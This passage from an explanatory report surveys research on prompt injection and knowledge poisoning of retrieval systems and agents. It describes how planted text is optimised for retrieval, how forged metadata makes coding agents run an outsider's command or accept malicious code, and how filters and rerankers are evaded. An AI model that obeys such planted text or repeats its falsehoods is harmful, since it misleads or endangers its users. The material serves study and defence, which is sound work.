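Chang and colleagues reduced the structure to two parts, one written for retrieval and one carrying the instruction, and tested how well the first part could get an arbitrary instruction retrieved. Their attacker cannot see the corpus or the parameters of the search system or the language model, but can add one text to the corpus and request embeddings from the embedding model. To write the retrieval part, the attacker samples many short token sequences, scores each by how similar it makes the whole text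 to the question, and repeatedly samples more sequences like the best ones. This takes up to 150,000 requests per question and costs about $0.21 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

The researchers used 11 public corpora from BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, on subjects from finance to medicine. For each of 100 questions per corpus, they planted one text and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. The text contained an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything. Without a retrieval part, the search never returned the text in any corpus. The table gives results for six corpora with retrieval parts of different lengths.

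| Corpus | Documents | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 26,000 | 24.0% | 78.2% | 100% |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 58,000 | 31.6% | 73.4% | 97.8% |
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 171,000 | 0.4% | 7.6% | 87.6% |
| HotpotQA (encyclopaedia) | 5.2 million | 11.4% | 80.4% | 100% |
| FEVER (encyclopaedia) | 5.4 million | 10.2% | 62.4% | 99.8% |
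| MS MARCO (web passages) | 8.8 million | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| Average of all 11 | | 28.4% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

Corpus size did not reliably predict how hard the attack was. With ten tokens, the planted text reached the top five more often among FEVER's 5.4 million documents than among TREC-COVID's 171,000. Competition from clean documents explained more. In NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack always worked, the fifth clean document scored about 0.64 on average. In MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions on which the attack worked and 0.82 for those on which it failed. The link between competition and failure follows almost directly from the ranking rule, so the more useful finding is that millions of documents offer little protection if few of them answer the question.

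These results all come from one open embedding model. The researchers also tried seven others, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, but only on FiQA. Retrieval was nearly perfect when the attacker optimised the text for the model that the system used.

Texts optimised for one embedding model worked unevenly on others. They transferred well within Alibaba's Qwen family, but texts made with the smallest Qwen3 model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's model. Texts made with OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the eight models and exceeded 60% on all except Contriever. Chang and colleagues conclude that an attacker probably needs to know or guess which embedding model the target uses. The position of the added tokens also matters more for some embedding models than for others. When the researchers moved tokens optimised for the start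 of a text, most models still ranked the text in the top five more than half the time, but OpenAI's rate fell from 80% to almost zero. Optimising for the new position raised it to 60%.

### Three defences at the search stage

The attacker in these tests also knows the question in advance, which is a strong assumption. Chang and colleagues relaxed it by having a model paraphrase each question before the search. The retrieval rate fell by less than 10 percentage points on most corpora, but dropped to about 44% on TREC-COVID. They then tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the paraphrasing defence. Optimising the text for several paraphrases at once restored its retrieval rate on a different set of paraphrases. On MS MARCO the rate rose to 79.1%, higher than the 69.8% without the defence. Paraphrases keep the question's meaning, so the result shows less about an attacker who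 wrongly guesses what people will ask.

Their second defence was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and strings of optimised tokens tend to score high. On FiQA, the planted texts had an average perplexity of 154.1, compared with 46.6 for the clean documents, so a filter could use the difference to detect them. A simple change to the planted texts lowered their perplexity to 14.4, below the clean average. A filter that also rejected unusually predictable text might catch the changed texts, but it would probably discard some standard forms and notices too.

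Masking replaces some tokens in each document with a placeholder before the system computes the document's embedding. Replacing ten tokens at random left the retrieval rate at 100%. Replacing the tokens that the attacker had added lowered the rate substantially, but a defender wouldn't know which tokens those were, and many were ordinary words such as "business".

### From retrieval to action in a mailbox

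To measure both factors together, Chang and colleagues gave a mail assistant the messages of an employee at Enron, an energy company whose mail became a public research collection. They had a model write ten questions about the employee's work, such as how the company confirms deals with brokers. Many legitimate messages were relevant to these questions. For each question, they planted one email and ran the test five times.

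The table compares four ways of delivering the planted instruction. In the first, the researchers assume retrieval and supply the instruction alone. In the other three, the assistant has to find the email, which begins with the question, the ten optimised tokens, or both. In the script task, the instruction is to run a program that copies a private access key. In the phishing task, it is to add a fraudulent link to an email the user has asked the assistant to write.

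| Model, task and number of agents | Retrieval assumed | Question added | Optimised tokens added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, script, one agent | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, script, several agents | 58% | 56% | 72% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini, script, one agent | 4% | 18% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini, script, several agents | 54% | 56% | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-4o, phishing link, one agent | 77% | 38% | 66% | 84% |
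| GPT-4o-mini, phishing link, one agent | 87% | 51% | 64% | 74% |

The phishing task with GPT-4o illustrates the formula. When the email began with the question alone, the search returned it 56% of the time and the attack succeeded 38% of the time. So when the email was retrieved, the attack succeeded about 68% of the time (0.38/0.56). With both additions, the search always returned the email and the attack succeeded 84% of the time.

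In the script task with one agent, the search returned the email in every run, so GPT-4o's low rates come entirely from the second factor. With several agents, the same model's rate rose to as much as 80%. Chang and colleagues suggest the rate rose because the agent that ran the program received it from another agent and never saw the email or the user's question. They also rewrote the planted instruction for the test with several agents, so the number of agents may not explain the whole difference. Each percentage comes from 50 runs with only ten questions. OpenAI released both models in 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

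The assistants often rewrote the question before searching. For example, one searched for "deal discrepancies report" when asked how many deal discrepancies occur daily and what the most common types are. Emails with the optimised tokens still reached the top five results in at least 98% of runs.

Chang and colleagues presented the work at USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference. They acknowledge that they did not test reranking or hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keywords. These gaps matter because many systems no longer rely on embedding search alone.

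### Adding keywords to the search

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested hybrid search, scoring each document $d$ for a query $q$ as

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d).$$

Here $\hat v$ is the embedding score and $\hat b$ is the score from BM25, the keyword method, both rescaled from 0 to 1 for each query. The weight on the embedding score is $\alpha$, and the keyword score gets the rest. Suppose a planted document scores 1.0 on embeddings and 0.1 on keywords, while a clean one scores 0.8 and 0.7. With embeddings alone ($\alpha=1$), the planted document ranks higher. With $\alpha=0.5$, the clean document ranks higher because it scores 0.75 and the planted one scores 0.55.

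Thornton planted pairs of documents that work together in a collection of 67,941 posts from a computer security forum. In 50 attacks, embedding search returned both documents in the top five 38% of the time. Hybrid search never returned both, though it may have returned one of them. When the attacker optimised the documents for embeddings and keywords together, the pair was retrieved in 20% to 44% of trials, but this test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so the pair had less competition.

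In a sample of 2,000 encyclopaedia articles, hybrid search returned all 25 pairs at every setting. Thornton records these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, which would make them easy to notice. That is a reasonable way to define failure for an attacker who needs to stay hidden, but it shouldn't count as a success for the search method. The planted documents were about subjects such as bypassing a login system, and they probably ranked highly in part because an encyclopaedia has few passages on such subjects.

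A smaller test on 156,777 documents from a network security company supports the finding that attacks transfer poorly. Documents that Thornton optimised for other collections never worked there, but those optimised with the company's own embedding model always ranked first or second, though this was tested in only three scenarios.

Thornton also tested newer language models, but put the planted documents directly in their context windows. GPT-5.3 repeated the harmful technical advice in 46.7% of 15 scenarios, and Llama 4 did so in 93.3%. These figures concern only the second factor, and they measure whether a model passes on bad advice, not whether it carries out an order. The work is a preprint by one researcher, and it would be a mistake to multiply its percentages by the retrieval rates from the Enron tests.

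### Splitting and reranking

Rerankers tend to prefer passages that answer the question directly. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this preference defeats many attacks that work on a simpler system. The study tested three earlier methods for planting false answers, including PoisonedRAG, with six language models and three sets of questions. The methods succeeded 84% to 96% of the time when the system used embedding search alone, and 12% to 37% of the time when it also split documents into short passages and reranked them.

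Splitting causes part of the loss. Nie and colleagues measure it by dividing the score of a document's best passage by the score of the whole document:

$$\mathrm{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c} s(q,c)}{s(q,D)},$$

where $c$ runs over the passages of document $D$ and $s$ is similarity to the question $q$. If the whole document scores 0.80 and its best passage 0.25, the ratio is 0.31. With passages of 128 characters, the earlier methods had typical ratios of about 0.3. That is only about 20 words, much shorter than the few hundred tokens that Anthropic's guide describes. With 512 characters the ratios were about 0.4 higher, so ordinary splitting gives much less protection than the shortest setting suggests.

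The protection also depends on the attacker being unprepared for it. Nie and colleagues wrote planted documents in which each passage makes sense and answers the question on its own. They optimised these documents against rerankers of the same general type as the target's, and the attack succeeded 89% to 96% of the time with splitting and reranking in place. Most outsiders would know less than this attacker. The preprint's text and results table also differ on which part of the method matters most, so its exact figures deserve caution.

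The drop for the earlier methods seems to conflict with the results of De Stefano and colleagues, who included hybrid search and rerankers among their settings and found that configuration mattered little. The kind of planted text may explain the difference. A plain false statement on the right subject already looks like an answer, so a reranker is unlikely to put it last. By the same reasoning, rerankers should give a lower rank to text that consists of odd tokens and an unrelated instruction. But Nie and colleagues planted false answers and used no keyword search, and Thornton used no reranker, so neither study shows how often an instruction would get through both keyword search and a reranker.

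In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) propose two changes to the search stage to resist planted texts. One divides documents into parts to limit the influence of a planted document, and the other uses masking. They report lower attack success with four kinds of attack and four retrievers, but acknowledge that defences at this stage have limits.

### Agents that choose their own searches

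A research agent splits a request into smaller questions and writes its own query for each, so an attacker who knows the user's topic may still not know what the agent will search for. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes this as a retrieval barrier for any single planted page. It also describes how an attacker can avoid much of this barrier by making small edits to pages that agents already retrieve often. User-written pages are an obvious target because an outsider can edit them without having to make a new page rank well.

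Frequent searching also gives a planted page more chances. If each search has an independent probability $p$ of returning it, the probability that at least one of $m$ searches does is

$$1-(1-p)^m .$$

If the chance $p$ that one search retrieves a planted passage is 2%, the chance that at least one of 30 independent searches does is $1-0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. (The 2% and the 30 are invented for illustration.) Real searches aren't independent, because what an agent reads early affects its later queries. *FORGE* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this dependence. One planted document found early can change the research plan, so that the agent looks for related material and retrieves more planted documents.

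Appearing in search results may not be enough either. In the test environment of *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), a search returns only titles, addresses and dates, and the agent must decide which pages to open. The first factor then divides in two:

$$P(\text{read})=P(\text{listed})\times P(\text{opened}\mid\text{listed}).$$

The environment records what the model received, so researchers can distinguish an agent that rejected a false page from one that never opened it. It also plants the same number of pages in each attack condition, so more convincing pages don't appear stronger just because there are more of them.

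### When search optimisation becomes manipulation

Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank well in search engines. Generative-engine optimisation is the similar practice of making a site or brand more visible in answers written by language models. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, and a 2026 Google guide for website owners describes the practice as ordinary search optimisation under a new name. Much of this work is harmless. In the travel example, the agency could give its file a clear title and state in the first sentence which receipt to attach, so that the file would rank higher and employees would get better answers.

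A ranking formula scores a planted passage that answers the question clearly as highly as an honest one, so the score does not distinguish honest from dishonest optimisation. Whether optimisation is honest depends on what the page contains and who can see it. The agency goes too far if it fills the file with phrases about visas and parking so that the file is retrieved for questions it doesn't answer. Showing one text to people and another to software is deceptive even if each sentence is true, and *Security of Deep Research Agents* lists this among the attacks on research agents. Criminals also use ranking methods to promote fraudulent pages. A sentence that tells the assistant to recommend the agency over its competitors is an indirect prompt injection, even if a marketing department wrote it.

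Some cases are harder to classify. The same survey describes SIREN, a method that repeatedly rewrites the web pages an agent retrieves until the agent recommends a chosen product or company first. A business that tests different descriptions of its own product and keeps the most successful one does something similar. If the descriptions are true and customers see the same page as the agent, most people would call that marketing. It becomes manipulation when the claims are false, or when the wording works only because a model responds to something a human reader would ignore.

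An organisation can also use optimisation to protect its own corpus. If the finance department writes several clear passages that answer the common questions about expenses, an outsider's passage needs a higher score to outrank them. De Stefano and colleagues found that redundant clean documents weaken attacks, which suggests that the extra passages would also help when a planted one is retrieved.

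## What can a planted passage do without giving an order?

A planted passage can put false statements into a model's answer even if the model refuses every order in the passage. The developer of a retrieval system asks the model to use what the passages state, so the model can repeat a falsehood while doing exactly what the developer asked.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes attribution confusion from judgment manipulation. In attribution confusion, an agent mistakes a sentence in an outside text for an instruction from its user. In judgment manipulation, the text sways the agent's decision even though the agent doesn't mistake it for an instruction. For example, an agent reviewing a scientific paper has to read it, which gives the paper's author a way to influence the verdict. Training a model to ignore planted orders addresses only attribution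 confusion.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on planted falsehoods. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the corpus to make the system give that answer. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the system's language model.

Each planted text has to meet two conditions. It must rank among the top $K$ results (the retrieval condition), and a model that reads this text alone must give the false answer (the generation condition). The researchers had GPT-4 write texts of about 30 words and tested each one by asking the question with only that text as context. This took one to three attempts per text on average. In the version for an attacker who knows nothing about the search system, they also put the question in front of the text to help retrieval.

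In one of their examples, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the false answer is Tim Cook, then head of Apple. The planted text reads like a news item about a surprising change of leadership in 2024 and contains no instruction.

The tests used 100 factual questions from each of three standard sets, with corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The researchers planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. All these models are now several generations old. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar average for PoisonedRAG, 92%, from their own comparison of attacks.

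Zou and colleagues also planted orders that told the model which answer to give. These succeeded 62%, 93% and 71% of the time on the three sets, less often than the falsehoods. Part of the gap arose because the search returned the orders less often on two of the sets. On HotpotQA, where it returned nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, the falsehoods succeeded only six percentage points more often than the orders with these older models.

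Plain falsehoods without the repeated question also worked well, at 69%, 100% and 57%. So a person who publishes a false claim on the right subject, without tailoring it to the search system, may achieve much of the same effect.

The scoring slightly overstates some of the results, because an attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

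The attack would be hard to notice in routine testing. In a test of 1,000 other questions, the planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3% and changed none of the answers. An agent that could search several times was less vulnerable than the simple system, but the attack still succeeded on 52% to 72% of questions.

### False passages among true ones

With five planted texts and five places, the model in the main tests had almost no other evidence. Zou and colleagues therefore also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted:

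| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single false passage beside four clean ones thus succeeded about half the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. The table can't confirm or refute this, because a clean passage doesn't necessarily contain the answer. Without any attack, the system answered only 70% to 83% of the questions correctly, so for some questions the planted text may have been the only passage that offered an answer.

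Retrieving more passages weakens the attack, but by less than the smaller share of planted passages would suggest. When about five of 50 retrieved passages were planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. The later discussion of provenance covers how a system might compare passages and discount suspicious ones.

More recent attacks try to use only one text per question. The 2025 paper proposes CorruptRAG, which works this way, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) sets the same limit. One document is easier to plant than five, and it leaves no group of similar texts for a defender to find.

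Evidence on newer models is more limited. In Thornton's small test, GPT-5.3 repeated planted technical advice half as often as Llama 4. The difference suggests that some recent models are better at recognizing unreliable text, but a model could also have rejected the advice because it was recognizably harmful, which a false date or account number is not.

### When a passage contradicts the model's training

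A model also has knowledge from its training, which may contradict a passage. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore states the generation condition more strictly than Zou and colleagues do, requiring the planted text to override what the model already knows. Developers can't make the model always favor its trained knowledge, because one purpose of retrieval is to supply facts newer than the training data.

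The developer's instructions affect whether a planted passage works. In the PoisonedRAG tests, the prompt instructed the model to answer from the supplied passages, or to reply "I don't know" if they did not contain the answer. A model that followed this prompt would give the false answer even if it could have answered correctly without the passages. The success rates therefore partly reflect how well the model followed the prompt, as well as whether it treated the passage as true. They might have been lower if the prompt had allowed the model to contradict the passages.

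A planted text can also explain why its claim contradicts what the model learned in training. The report about Tim Cook presents its claim as recent news, and a model whose training data end in 2023 cannot rule out an appointment in 2024. A plausible explanation is harder to write for a fact that doesn't change. For a question about the name of the ion CH₃COO⁻, GPT-4 wrote a planted text set in a "chemically-revised universe" where the acetate ion is called the sulfate ion. Given this text, GPT-3.5 still gave the correct answer, "acetate ion".

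Zou and colleagues attribute this failure to parametric bias, a model's tendency to keep to its trained knowledge. But the planted text also contained the correct name, so GPT-3.5 could have taken it from there. A planted text can also mention the correct answer and still mislead a model. One text denied that quartz is the most stable mineral at the earth's surface and named diamond instead, and GPT-4 answered "diamond".

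Clean passages can also affect the answer. GPT-4 was asked who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?" and given a planted text that credited John Newton and a clean one that credited William Chatterton Dix. It answered Dix, which is correct. Here too, trained knowledge and the clean passage support the same answer, so the example doesn't show which one decided it. The experiments in *Authority Bias in Language Models* indicated that the apparent source of a claim matters as well. Separating these influences would require holding the planted passage fixed while varying the model's trained knowledge and the other text in its context.

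A model has probably never learned the answers to many questions about a company, such as its internal deadlines or account numbers. If a planted passage gives a false answer, only the other passages in the context window can contradict it.

### Fluent answers without content

An attacker may want the system to give no useful answer. Earlier attacks of this kind made the model refuse openly, which users notice. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, study soft failures, in which the response is fluent and on topic but gives no definite answer. In their example, a user asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California". The model discusses the song at length, then cites invented disagreements between sources and leaves the question open.

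Developers train models to express uncertainty when the evidence conflicts, and the attack relies on this. A single planted document creates the appearance of conflict. Its opening addresses the user's question so that the search returns it, and the rest gives reasons to doubt any definite answer. An auxiliary language model writes several versions and repeatedly revises them based on the target system's answers. The attacker sees only those answers and works without access to the target model's parameters.

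To measure the effect, the researchers had a language model give each answer an Answer Utility Score based on whether the answer resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of the text is new information rather than background. A continuous score can detect a loss of usefulness that a search for refusal phrases would miss.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three sets, covering encyclopaedia facts, questions that combine several facts, and financial advice. They selected only questions that the system answered substantively without an attack. The planted documents produced soft failures in more than 79% of cases and open refusals in less than 15%. Most of these tests used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023. The researchers report that the documents also worked on commercial models without further adjustment, though they tested those models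 less extensively.

The Answer Utility Score also guided the revisions of the planted document, so the attack may be partly tuned to what lowers this particular judge's scores. Ratings by people who needed the answers would be stronger evidence.

Soft failures complicate the defence against false answers. A model that becomes more cautious whenever passages disagree is less likely to repeat a falsehood, but a single planted document can more easily make the model's answers useless. Users may also blame a vague answer on a gap in the corpus and never report it.

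### Forged records in an agent's input

The attacks so far put false or misleading content in the body of a document. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forge the information around the body, such as the name of the document's author. Researchers at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the security company Largosoft published the paper in July 2026.

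A tool that returns an employee's mail might list a sender and a body for each message, with punctuation marking where each part begins and ends. The mail service fills in the sender, which the agent has reason to trust, but whoever wrote the message controls the body. If that body imitates the layout of a second message from a colleague, ordinary software still parses it all as one message because it follows exact rules, but a language model infers the layout and may interpret it as two.

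Choi and colleagues write the difference from instruction injection as follows. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, with $\Vert$ meaning that one text contains another as an addition. In both attacks, the model receives $D_A$ inside $D_U$. A successful instruction injection makes it respond almost as if the text were part of the instructions:

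$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T,\,D_U\Vert D_A))\approx \mathrm{LLM}(I\Vert D_A,\,(D_T,D_U)).$$

A successful agent data injection makes it respond almost as if the text were part of the trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T,\,D_U\Vert D_A))\approx \mathrm{LLM}(I,\,(D_T\Vert D_A,\,D_U)).$$

Knowledge poisoning requires neither confusion. A CV with invented work experience can mislead a screening system even if the system correctly identifies the applicant as the author.

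The researchers first tested six models, all from the second half of 2025, outside any agent. They gave each model a set of records or a summary of a web page and asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. The attack succeeded if the model answered with the forged data.

| Model | Structured records | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
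| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The test has 157 cases across seven kinds of data, so small differences between models mean little. The forged punctuation did not have to be correct, since GPT-5.2 accepted some characters with no structural function in the format about as often as the correct ones. Complete forged records worked better than isolated fields, which suggests that the models respond to the overall shape of a record.

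### Attacks on six products

Choi and colleagues then demonstrated the attack on web agents and coding agents. Two of the demonstrations used GitHub, a site where programmers share code, discuss bugs and propose changes.

| Forged data | Where the attacker wrote it | Products affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button's identifier | A product review | Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity, Nanobrowser | The agent tried to open more of a review and clicked "Buy Now" |
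| A comment's author and role | A public discussion of a fault | Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI | The agent ran an outsider's command as the project maintainer's fix |
| The record of an earlier check | The description of a proposed code change | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent accepted malicious code without reading it |

These demonstrations do not include a success rate for each product. The button attack works because the agent refers to page elements by short identifiers. When these are numbered in order, an attacker can predict the purchase button's identifier and attach it to a harmless description. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers.

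Several of the products ask the user before they act, but this offered little protection. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without showing which element it would click or why. The coding agents gave reasons based on the forged data, so a developer would read that the maintainer had recommended the command.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that the three companies had confirmed the attack as valid but that his team knew of no fix, released or planned. The site knew of no public report of anyone using the attack outside research. An attacker has to know how the agent formats its data, which is easy to find out for open-source or locally run software and harder for a cloud service.

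### Why searches for orders miss it

Choi and colleagues compared the two kinds of injection by running an agent based on GPT-5.2 through simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With no added defence, 0.2% of 935 instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. The instruction injections came from an existing public test, so developers may have trained against similar ones, and new ones might do better. Even so, the gap is far wider than the one between instructions and falsehoods in the PoisonedRAG tests.

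Llama Prompt Guard 2, an input filter that looks for malicious commands, flagged 326 of the instruction attacks but none of the data attacks, whose forged records contained no commands.

A different defence checks whether the agent's next action fits the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 data attacks pass because the actions did fit. For example, a user who asks for the maintainer's fix has asked for a command to run, and the agent is wrong only about who wrote the command. The check referred the other 14 cases to a person, but gave the correct reason in only one of them. Making the agent plan its steps before reading outside data lowered the attacks' success rate only to 40.7%, because a sound plan can still use a forged value.

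Training a model to rank roles doesn't separate real data from forged data either, because the real sender's name and the forged one arrive in the same tool message and have the same rank.

Random codes in the field names reduced the success rate to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a payment in a transaction history. Only strict tracking of where each value came from stopped every data attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

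### A false account number

Suppose the employee from the travel example has received an advance for a trip and has to return the unused part. The finance handbook gives the correct account. Someone with a stolen supplier's password uploads a file to the shared folder, and the assistant retrieves it. The table shows four things the file could contain:

| Content of the file | What can go wrong | Does ignoring planted orders help? |
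|---|---|---|
| An order to send the money to the attacker's account | The assistant obeys an outsider | Yes |
| A statement that the company's account changed last month, with the attacker's number | The assistant gives the false number | No |
| A claim that departments disagree about which account is valid | The assistant gives no usable answer | No |
| The attacker's number under an imitation of the finance handbook's heading | The assistant attributes the false number to the finance department | No |

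The statement that the account has changed also explains any disagreement with the handbook. If the assistant retrieves both passages, it may treat the handbook as out of date. It cannot determine from its training which number is right.

An assistant that only answers questions leaves the transfer to the employee, who might notice that the number is unfamiliar. An agent with access to a payment tool could make the requested transfer itself. *SPA* (2026) describes this case, in which the agent follows the user's intended steps exactly but sends the money to an attacker's bank account.

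*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. That rule would exclude flattery or pressure in the supplier's file but not the account number, which the task requires. To reject that number, the agent needs evidence about who may set the company's account details.

The employee could try to supply that rule by telling the assistant to rely only on the finance handbook. But if the harness leaves out the passages' stored origins when it joins them, the assistant has to recognise the handbook by its heading, which the attacker has copied.

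## Does this happen outside the laboratory?

People plant text for language models on live websites and in real emails, and researchers have shown that such text can extract private data from a commercial product. Confirmed losses are much rarer in the public record. Planted text does harm only if a model reads it, acts on it and has access to something valuable, but a survey of web pages shows only that the text exists.

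### Counting injections on the web

The most detailed count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The addresses covered 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as a company's website). The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on an order to disregard earlier instructions. They then checked whether each match addressed a model or merely quoted an injection, as tutorials and news articles do. More than half of the matches in Common Crawl did not address a model.

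The remaining 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000. The researchers added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, which catalogue servers by probing internet addresses and can find machines that no web page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Because the researchers asked Censys and Shodan only for matching pages, the larger total can't be used to calculate how common injections are.

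In the Common Crawl part, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that other people supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in users' comments and posts. The typical author therefore controls the page, but is still an outsider to anyone whose assistant opens it.

Most of the texts are copies of each other. Khodayari and colleagues grouped those that differed by only a few words and obtained 363 templates, of which 54 cover 95% of cases. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers, which occurs 3,504 times. Another is an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely. It occurs on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the collection, and almost always just once per host, so the number of affected hosts depends heavily on this one template.

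### What the planted texts ask for

The researchers sorted the injections by aim. One text can have several aims, so the rows of the table add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | What a typical text tells the model to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt processing | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random or endless output |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Leave the page out of training data |
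| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Put a telltale phrase in a form or job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task for another one |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, or trust no source except this page |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues class injections as defensive if they aim to protect content or expose automated visitors. These two aims account for at most 7,189 injections, or 47%. Many people who write such injections object to scrapers, programs that copy web content in bulk, often to train models. Some employers use injections to catch applicants who let an agent fill in the form.

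Defensive instructions are often hard to tell from attacks. The researchers count an instruction to return random numbers as offensive, but one of their examples combines it with terms for anyone who trains a model on the site. Whoever wrote it probably wanted to spoil a scraper's data. The same instruction could also spoil a summary for someone whose assistant opened the page only to read it.

Texts with a clear criminal use are rare in this collection. Besides the 13 attempts at data theft, 157 texts contain commands meant to disrupt a computer or database, for example by deleting its contents. In another 48, a job candidate uses hidden text to ask a screening system for a favourable rating. Even a few such texts can matter, because a hiring system makes decisions about people and a customer-support agent may have access to private records.

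About 70% of the injections are in parts of a response that browsers don't display. More than half of all injections are in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends before a page. Others are in code comments or descriptions written for search engines. One non-standard header, X-LLM, carries injections on 1,017 hosts, almost exactly the number for the template with the endless phrase. A configuration shared by many servers may therefore explain both.

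The remaining 4,608 injections are in ordinary page elements, but few of these are visible either. When the researchers loaded the pages in a browser in January 2026, they found 236 that a visitor could see and 2,703 that the page hid, for instance with faint colours or tiny type. Most of the others had disappeared. Concealment is weak evidence of bad intent, since an owner who wants to address only machines has a good reason to hide the text from readers.

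The practice was at least a year old by October 2025. Khodayari and colleagues looked up the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of websites, and found that 65.8% of the pages archived a year earlier already contained an injection. This figure leaves out injections removed before October 2025, so it probably overstates how long an injection usually lasts.

Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and were concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. An agent that opens only the top search results may therefore encounter fewer injections than their share of all pages suggests, unless whoever planted the injection also tried to raise the page's search ranking.

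### Testing the texts on models

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct injections at random, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injection.

| Format of the page | Injection followed | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
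| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed injections most often in plain text, where the three smallest models followed 8.0% of them and the other groups followed 2.4% to 3.4%. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rate in plain text to the lack of markup, which would otherwise show a model that a sentence is in a comment or an invisible box.

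The failed runs complicate this comparison. Pages in the longer formats exceeded some models' context windows, and a model that produces no answer can't obey an injected instruction. Excluding these runs raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for the raw response, so on average they explain little of the gap. But small models, which were the most likely to obey, also failed most often. The snapshot is better evidence that structure helps, because its rate was 1.1% and few of its runs failed.

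Headers appear only in the raw response, so a model that received plain text, HTML or a snapshot never saw an injection in a header. The sample presumably includes some such cases, and the published rates don't separate them from injections that the model received but ignored.

The two closed commercial models, including GPT-5.4, pointed out the injected text in 25.1% of their runs, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

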